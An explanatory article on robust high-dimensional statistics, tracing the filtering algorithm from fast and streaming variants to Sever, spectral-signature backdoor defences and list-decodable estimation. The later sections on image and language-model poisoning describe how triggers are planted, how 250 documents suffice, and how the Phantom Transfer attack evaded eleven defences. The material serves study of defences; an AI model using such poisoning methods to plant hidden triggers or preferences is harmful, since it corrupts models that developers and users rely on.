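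The method did better on data built to contain several groups of outliers, such as small photographs in which those in each group shared a dead pixel. It beat both the top eigenvector and the distance from the mean over a wide range of α on the photographs, on word data and on synthetic data. On the synthetic data, its lead over the top eigenvector grew with the number of directions. The comparisons on photographs and words favoured it in one respect, because Dong and colleagues first rescaled the data using a separate clean sample. Without such a sample, large natural variation among the inliers in one direction can look like the effect of outliers.

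### Averaging in blocks

Depersin and Lecué (2019), in *Robust subgaussian estimation of a mean vector in nearly linear time*, removed the factor 1/ε⁶ independently and at about the same time, but kept the SDPs. They split the data at random into K blocks, average each block, and run a version of Cheng and colleagues' dual SDP on the K averages. If K is at least 300 times the number of outliers, at most one block in 300 contains an outlier, so the solver needs only constant accuracy, however small ε is.

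Averaging each block of m points also reduces the variance to at most 1/m in every direction, so a constant fraction of bad blocks causes an error of order 1/√m. If the number of blocks K is proportional to εn, this error is again of order √ε. The algorithm takes time nd, up to logarithmic factors, to succeed with constant probability, and a longer run makes the probability of failure exponentially small in K. The user does not have to know the covariance or the exact number of outliers.

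The theorem is far from practical, however. Because K cannot exceed n, the theorem as stated covers only ε up to 1/300, and one constant in the error bound is about 28,000. Depersin and Lecué did not try to optimise these numbers. Their guarantee also does not improve on √ε when the inliers are sub-Gaussian, whereas Dong and colleagues' guarantee does.

A year later, *List-Decodable Mean Estimation in Nearly-PCA Time* (2020) applied the multiplicative-weights approach to data in which only one in every k points is an inlier. Such data may consist of k equally plausible clusters, so no single estimate can work. The algorithm instead returns O(k) candidates, at least one of which is within order √k of the true mean when the inliers' variance is at most 1. For k up to about √d, it takes time ndk, roughly as long as computing the k leading eigenvectors.

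### Fewer rounds and less memory

Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues (2023), in *Streaming Algorithms for High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, give a simpler fast filter that does not use multiplicative weights. Let B be the covariance matrix minus roughly the identity, so that its eigenvalues measure excess variance. The filter scores each point x by the squared length of B^(log d)(x − μ), which gives a direction with excess λ a weight of λ^(2 log d). For d = 1,000, a direction with half the maximum excess gets about 1/14,000 of the top direction's weight, so even a thousand such directions together have little effect on the score. The filter acts together on all the directions whose excess is close to the maximum.

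To bound the number of rounds, the proof uses a potential, the sum of λ^(2 log d) over all d eigenvalues of B. Each round multiplies this potential by a constant below 1. The sum includes the largest eigenvalue's term, so that eigenvalue must fall too. The potential starts at no more than about (d/ε)^(O(log d)), so it reaches the target in on the order of log d · log(d/ε) rounds. The constant in the proof is 0.9999, so the bound shows how the number of rounds grows but doesn't give a usable estimate of it. The proof needs only stability, so it covers both sub-Gaussian and heavier-tailed inliers under strong contamination.

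Having few rounds also saves memory. Earlier algorithms stored the whole dataset, which takes at least d² numbers because n must be at least d. A program could instead reread the data in every round and store only the filters, each a direction and a cut-off. Since a direction has d coordinates, the filters from d rounds would still take about d² numbers, but those from a polylogarithmic number of rounds (a power of log(d/ε)) take only about d.

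The streaming algorithm reads each point only once, so Diakonikolas and colleagues treat the filters as a rule for accepting or rejecting new points. Accepted points are samples from a cleaner distribution, and the algorithm uses them to construct the next filter. Whenever the batch algorithm would reread its data, for instance to multiply a vector by the covariance again, the streaming algorithm uses fresh points instead.

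This requires about d times more data, or d²/ε points under bounded covariance and d²/ε² for sub-Gaussian inliers. For d = 10,000 and ε = 0.01 under bounded covariance, the batch filter needs about a million points, or 80 gigabytes at eight bytes per number. The streaming version reads ten billion points but needs a modest multiple of 80 kilobytes of memory. Its errors are of the same order as before, and its running time is nearly linear in the length of the stream.

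The adversary is weaker in the single-pass setting. It chooses a distribution within total variation distance ε of the true one, and the points are drawn independently from that distribution. It can remove probability as well as add it, unlike in Huber's model, but it cannot see the sample before choosing. Against the strong adversary, the low-memory algorithm needs a polylogarithmic number of passes over the same data.

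### Covariances and sparse means

Estimating a covariance matrix takes longer because the answer has d² entries. For normal data with mean zero, the average of xxᵀ is the covariance, so one can treat each matrix xxᵀ as a point with d² coordinates and estimate its mean robustly. Diakonikolas and colleagues' streaming algorithm for this problem takes time nd² and memory d², up to logarithmic factors. The running time is nearly linear in the size of the expanded points, but d times the size of the original data. The algorithm also needs about d⁴/ε² points, compared with d²/ε² for methods that store the data. With d = 100 and ε = 0.1, that is ten billion points instead of a million. The error, measured relative to the true covariance, is of order ε log(1/ε).

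Sparse means pose a different difficulty. If at most k of the mean's d coordinates are non-zero, the number of points needed for a good estimate should depend on k and only logarithmically on d. With so few points, the empirical covariance has large eigenvalues even if the data are clean, so the ordinary variance test is useless. The filter must instead restrict its test to directions with at most k non-zero coordinates. Finding the direction with the most variance among these is called sparse principal component analysis (sparse PCA), and it is NP-hard even to approximate beyond a certain constant factor. The standard alternative is to solve an SDP, but existing general solvers take at least order d⁴ steps.

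*Fast Algorithms for Sparse PCA and Robust Sparse Estimation*, from September 2026, reduces the running time to d² + d·k^(O(log k)). This is about d² only when k grows more slowly than any power of d. If some k-sparse direction has variance above 2, the algorithm returns either a direction with O(k²) non-zero coordinates or a matrix that satisfies the SDP's constraints. Either one is evidence of a variance of at least 1, and the filter can use it to score points. The algorithm finds this evidence by linking coordinates that have large correlations and searching small neighbourhoods in the resulting network.

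With this test, the filter achieves an error of order ε, up to logarithmic factors, on a sub-Gaussian sample of order k² log d/ε² points with variance 1 in every direction. It runs in time d²·k^(O(log k)) times a power of 1/ε. The paper also repairs a gap in earlier proofs that the SDP-based filter works for all such sub-Gaussian data. Those proofs had misapplied a standard probability inequality and were valid only for normal data.

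Even d² can exceed the size of the input, since sparse problems often have far fewer points than coordinates. For very small samples, the same paper gives a version of the test that takes about d^1.72 steps, again times k^(O(log k)). It finds the strongly correlated pairs of coordinates without computing all d² correlations. The corresponding robust estimators also run in less than d² time, but they need more data.

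## How did filtering become a standard tool, and how well does it work on real data?

*Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical*, which first appeared at a conference in 2017, made the filter usable. Diakonikolas and colleagues added the adjustable cut-off described earlier, got the filter to work with nearly the minimum number of points, and tested it on a laptop.

To test mean estimation, they generated normal data in 100 to 400 dimensions and made a tenth of the points noise. Each test used 1,000 points per dimension, so the largest had 400,000. Their benchmark was the average of the clean points alone, which is what a perfect outlier detector would give. The filter's error was almost identical to the benchmark's for every number of dimensions tested. The plain average, pruning and the geometric median got worse as the number of dimensions grew, as the theory predicts. So did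 RANSAC, an older method that fits many small random subsamples in the hope that one contains no outliers. Only Lai and colleagues' halving method came close to the filter.

The gap was wider for the covariance. These tests used 5% noise and stopped at 100 dimensions because the fourth moments took too much memory to go further. The filter's error exceeded the benchmark's by about 0.0001 in the higher dimensions. For Lai and colleagues' method, the excess was between 0.1 and 2.

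These were favourable conditions. The inliers were exactly normal, and the noise followed fixed recipes instead of adapting to the filter.

### A map of Europe with some people missing

The same paper also used real genetic data. In 2008, geneticists had plotted 1,387 Europeans along the two directions in which their DNA records varied most. The plot looked like a map of Europe, with people from neighbouring countries next to each other.

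Diakonikolas and colleagues took a 20-dimensional version of these records and added fake records. This made the map unrecognisable, and pruning did not restore it. When they estimated the covariance with the filter and plotted the data along its top two directions, the map was recognisable again. Lai and colleagues' method gave a similar but more skewed map. They compared the maps by eye because there is no true answer to measure against.

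The filter also removed real people, mostly from Eastern Europe and Turkey. Only four people in the data were from Turkey, and Diakonikolas and colleagues thought it reasonable for a robust method to treat them as outliers in a mostly Western European dataset.

I think this follows directly from the filter's guarantee. The data can't distinguish four real people who differ from the rest in the same way from four planted points, and the guarantee limits only the total number of inliers lost, not which ones. For the randomised filter that limit is 6εn, which for 1,387 people and ε = 1% is 83 people. All 83 could come from the same few countries. Losing them would barely change an estimate of the average European, but it could leave someone studying Turkish genetics with no data. So whether the filter made a mistake here depends on which population the user meant to study, and it is worth checking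 the removed points before discarding them.

### From averages to trained models

Training a model means adjusting its parameters to lower the average loss, where the loss measures the model's error on each training example. Each example has a gradient, a vector that gives the direction in which changing the parameters would raise its loss fastest. Training converges to parameters at which the gradients average to zero. An attacker therefore has to shift the average gradient to change the result, and the filter protects averages from such shifts.

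Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2018), in *Sever*, turned this into a wrapper for ordinary training methods:

1. Train the model as usual on all the data.
2. Compute every example's gradient at the final parameters and subtract the average.
3. Find the direction in which the gradients vary most, and score each example by its squared gradient along it.
4. Remove high-scoring examples and retrain, until the filter removes nothing.

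Linear regression predicts a number y from features x as w · x, and an example's gradient is x(w · x − y). If forged examples all shift w in the same direction, their gradients align, which raises the variance of the gradients in that direction. Filtering only after training has finished saves time because a filtering round takes longer than a training step.

If the inliers' gradients have variance at most σ² in every direction, Sever stops at parameters where the true average gradient is at most of order σ√ε, whatever the dimension. But the theory can require enormous samples. The theorem for linear regression requires about d⁵/ε² points, which would be around 10¹⁵ for the drug data below, whereas the experiment had 3,084.

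The task for the drug data was to predict the biological activity of molecules from 410 features. The attack planted examples that cancelled the correlation between features and activity, so that ordinary regression would predict the same value for every molecule. The second task was to detect spam among emails from the energy company Enron, with 4,137 training emails and 5,116 features. The table gives the mean squared error on test data for the drug task and the share of test emails misclassified for the spam task.

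| Task | Outliers added | Error on clean data | Sever | Other defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug activity | 10% | 1.23 | 1.42 | 1.51 to 2.33 |
| Spam | 1% | 3% | 7.3% | 13.4% to 20.5% |

Sever's lead over the best alternative is small on the drug data and large on spam. The spam figure is its worst result across all attacks tried. With 3% outliers, however, its error rose to 13.5%. Six of 48 attacks used planted emails that the model at first classified correctly. Such emails have zero gradient, so Sever could not detect them until it had removed other outliers and retrained. A third round brought the error on all six down to 7.4% or less.

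In the experiments, Diakonikolas and colleagues gave Sever the fraction of outliers and tuned the training settings on clean data. A real user would not have either advantage.

### Backdoors in image classifiers

In a backdoor attack, the attacker adds a small mark to some training images and gives them a false label. The trained model then works normally, except that it assigns the false label to any image with the mark.

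Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, found that existing robust training methods, including Sever, did not reliably detect such images. Filtering the raw pixels also failed, because ordinary photographs vary so much that the mark is hard to detect. They succeeded by filtering the network's internal representations, the lists of numbers that a late layer computes for each image. Because the mark alone predicts the false label, training amplifies it in these representations, and the marked images end up far from the others.

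The method takes all the images with a given label, finds the top eigenvector of their representations, and scores each image by its squared distance along that eigenvector. It then removes the highest-scoring images, 1.5 times as many as the attacker could have planted, and retrains the model from scratch. This is a single round of filtering, without the final variance check.

Tran and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs with 5,000 training images per label. In one run, the attack used 250 marked images of planes labeled "bird" and succeeded 74% of the time. The method missed 57 of those images, but after retraining the attack succeeded 2% of the time, close to the 1.2% for a network trained on clean data. In most other runs, the method missed ten or fewer marked images. It also worked when Tran and colleagues merged cats and dogs into one class to make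 the clean images more varied.

Their proof that the method can separate the two groups requires the means to be at least √(6/ε) apart, if both groups have variance at most 1 in every direction. Rarer poison therefore has to lie farther out:

| Poisoned fraction | Distance required by the proof |
|---|---|
| 10% | 8 |
| 5% | 11 |
| 1% | 24 |
| 0.01% | 245 |

The condition is sufficient but not necessary, though it reflects a general limit. The filter may leave in outliers that barely move the mean. A backdoor can work without moving any mean by much, and the filter's guarantee does not cover such a backdoor.

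SPECTRE, a later defence from 2021, uses robust covariance estimation to make the poisoned examples stand out more. *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023) tested it on attacks against distilled datasets, which are small synthetic replacements for large training sets. SPECTRE separated the poisoned examples on photographs of house numbers but not on CIFAR-10, and its accuracy on a third image set never exceeded 50%.

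### Poisoned language models

Recent evidence on language models is mostly less encouraging. In *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*, Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025) tested spectral signatures on models that write short descriptions of code. Their attacks hid triggers in 1%, 5% or 10% of the training examples. Without a defence, every attack succeeded 100% of the time.

The usual settings, which score examples along the top ten directions, stopped all three kinds of trigger at 1% poisoning but often failed at higher rates. Better settings sometimes helped. For one kind of trigger, they cut the attack's success rate from 100% to 4% at 5% poisoning, but at 10% the best setting still left it at 99%. No setting worked in every case, and Le and colleagues picked the best ones by measuring the attacks' success, which a defender facing an unknown trigger cannot do. On the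 newer Qwen2.5-Coder at 1% poisoning, tuned settings left attack success rates of 12.5%, 50% and 100% for the three triggers.

Two of their findings suggest the cause. At 1% poisoning, the attack's average success rate was 98% when examples were scored along only one to three directions, against 11% for ten or more. The poison was evidently not in the top few directions, where natural differences between programs were larger. At 5% and 10% poisoning, the share of poisoned examples removed had almost no correlation with whether the attack failed.

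The first finding shows stability failing, because real data often vary far more in a few directions than in the rest. If the clean variance along one direction is 100, 1% of outliers placed 10 units away raise it only to about 101. Clean data can also look unstable when there are too few points for the number of dimensions. With neural networks, the representations also come from a model trained on the poisoned data, so nobody knows in advance what their clean covariance should be.

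Attackers may also need very little poisoned data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. For the largest model, those documents were 0.00016% of the training text. With ε equal to that fraction, √(6/ε) is about 1,900.

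Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, built an attack with no visible trigger in the data. They told one model to love a target, such as the United Kingdom, and had it write short answers to everyday requests. They then deleted every answer that hinted at the target. Other models trained on the remaining answers still picked up the preference. The attack survived 11 defences that work on the data, including spectral signatures and SPECTRE. Even a classifier trained on labelled examples could identify which of five datasets an answer came from only about 30% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. A variance test can detect little in such data. In the main experiments, every example was poisoned, so a filter had no inliers to keep.

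*GradSentry* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a more successful defence, which scores each example without comparing it to the others. The score measures how evenly the example's gradient, arranged as a matrix, spreads over different directions. The paper lists spectral signatures and SPECTRE among the method's forerunners, and notes that many earlier methods suit only images or classification. On Llama-2-7B, an older open model, the defence caught every poisoned example in 16 combinations of dataset and attack, and cut the attacks' success to zero. However, on one of the four datasets, over 40% of the examples it removed were harmless. In all 16 cases, the attack also made the model add a malicious link to its answers, which is a much more obvious change than a hidden preference.

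### When most of the points are bad

Ordinary filtering needs most of the points to be inliers. When the fraction α of inliers is below one half, an algorithm can at best return a short list of candidate means.

Diakonikolas, Kane and Kongsgaard adapted the filter to this case in *List-Decodable Mean Estimation via Iterative Multi-Filtering* (2020). Like the original filter, their multi-filter projects the data onto a direction with too much variance. If almost all the points lie in one fairly compact interval, the inliers' mean must be in or near it, so the algorithm lowers the weight of points far outside it. If the points are spread over distant groups, any of which could be the inliers, the algorithm splits the data into two overlapping sets and continues with both. It chooses the overlap so that at least one set keeps nearly all the inliers.

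Repeated splitting could produce a huge number of sets, so the algorithm splits a set only where the squares of the two new sets' sizes add up to no more than the square of the original size. The squared sizes of all the sets therefore never sum to more than n². A set that still holds most of the inliers has at least order αn points, so there can be at most order 1/α² sets that large.

A final step shortens the list to on the order of 1/α candidates. If the inliers' variance is at most 1 in every direction, one candidate is within a constant multiple of log(1/α)/√α of the true mean, which is the best possible error apart from the logarithmic factor. The multi-filter runs in time at most about n²d/α², whereas the only earlier polynomial-time method for such data relied on the slow ellipsoid method. It can also separate a mixture of several populations by treating each in turn as the inliers.

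In *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation*, Chen, Compton and colleagues (2025) showed that when the inliers are normally distributed, a longer list of candidate means can reduce the error to any desired η. Their algorithm includes a new filter that uses higher moments to find a small subspace containing the plausible means. The list has to grow as exp(log²(1/α)/η²), up to a constant in the exponent, where α is the fraction of inliers. If that constant were 1 and a quarter of the points were inliers, an error of 0.5 would require about 2,000 candidates, and an error of 0.1 about 10⁸³.

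### The textbook, the prizes and Diakonikolas's public views

Researchers think highly of the filter. Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley statistician who co-wrote Sever, introduced the 2016 paper in Communications of the ACM. He wrote that later work had used filtering more than the convex program, the paper's other main technique. He also pointed newcomers to a University of Washington course and his own lecture notes. Cambridge University Press published Diakonikolas and Kane's textbook, *Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, in 2023.

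Researchers now take the filter from the textbook and use it as a component of other methods. *Contaminated Multi-task Learning with Heterogeneity* (2026) uses it as the core algorithm for learning several related tasks at once, and splits the stability condition into separate limits for the mean and the covariance. *Online change point detection under heavy-tailedness and contamination* (2026) uses filtering in a test for whether the mean of a data stream has shifted. In machine-learning security, *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) describes spectral signatures as part of a common approach to defending against poisoning.

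Diakonikolas received the 2024 Grace Murray Hopper Award, which the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) gives to an outstanding young computer professional (Robey, 2025, *Ilias Diakonikolas wins ACM Grace Hopper Award for breakthrough techniques*). The 2016 paper won the Gödel Prize in 2026. In the prize citation, SIGACT (2026), the ACM's group for theoretical computer science, credited the paper with the first polynomial-time algorithms for the problem with error independent of the dimension. It singled out the link between a distorted mean and excess variance, and wrote that the paper "helped launch modern algorithmic high-dimensional robust statistics".

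Diakonikolas has publicly presented the work as a response to fragile machine learning. In TWIML AI's *High-Dimensional Robust Statistics with Ilias Diakonikolas* (2020), a podcast interview, he said that "even a very tiny deviation from the assumed model" can make an algorithm very fragile. He distinguished his problem, in which the training data are corrupt from the start, from the better-known problem of manipulated inputs to a cleanly trained model. The interview's write-up names data poisoning by malicious users as a practical application. He discussed detecting data poisoning again on the ACM ByteCast podcast in October 2025, along with uses of the research in trustworthy AI.

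According to the 2020 write-up, practitioners had been slow to adopt these methods because the algorithms depend on eigenvector computations and are less automatic than the machine-learning community wants. At the time, Diakonikolas was trying to reformulate such problems so that stochastic gradient descent, the standard way to train models, could solve them directly.
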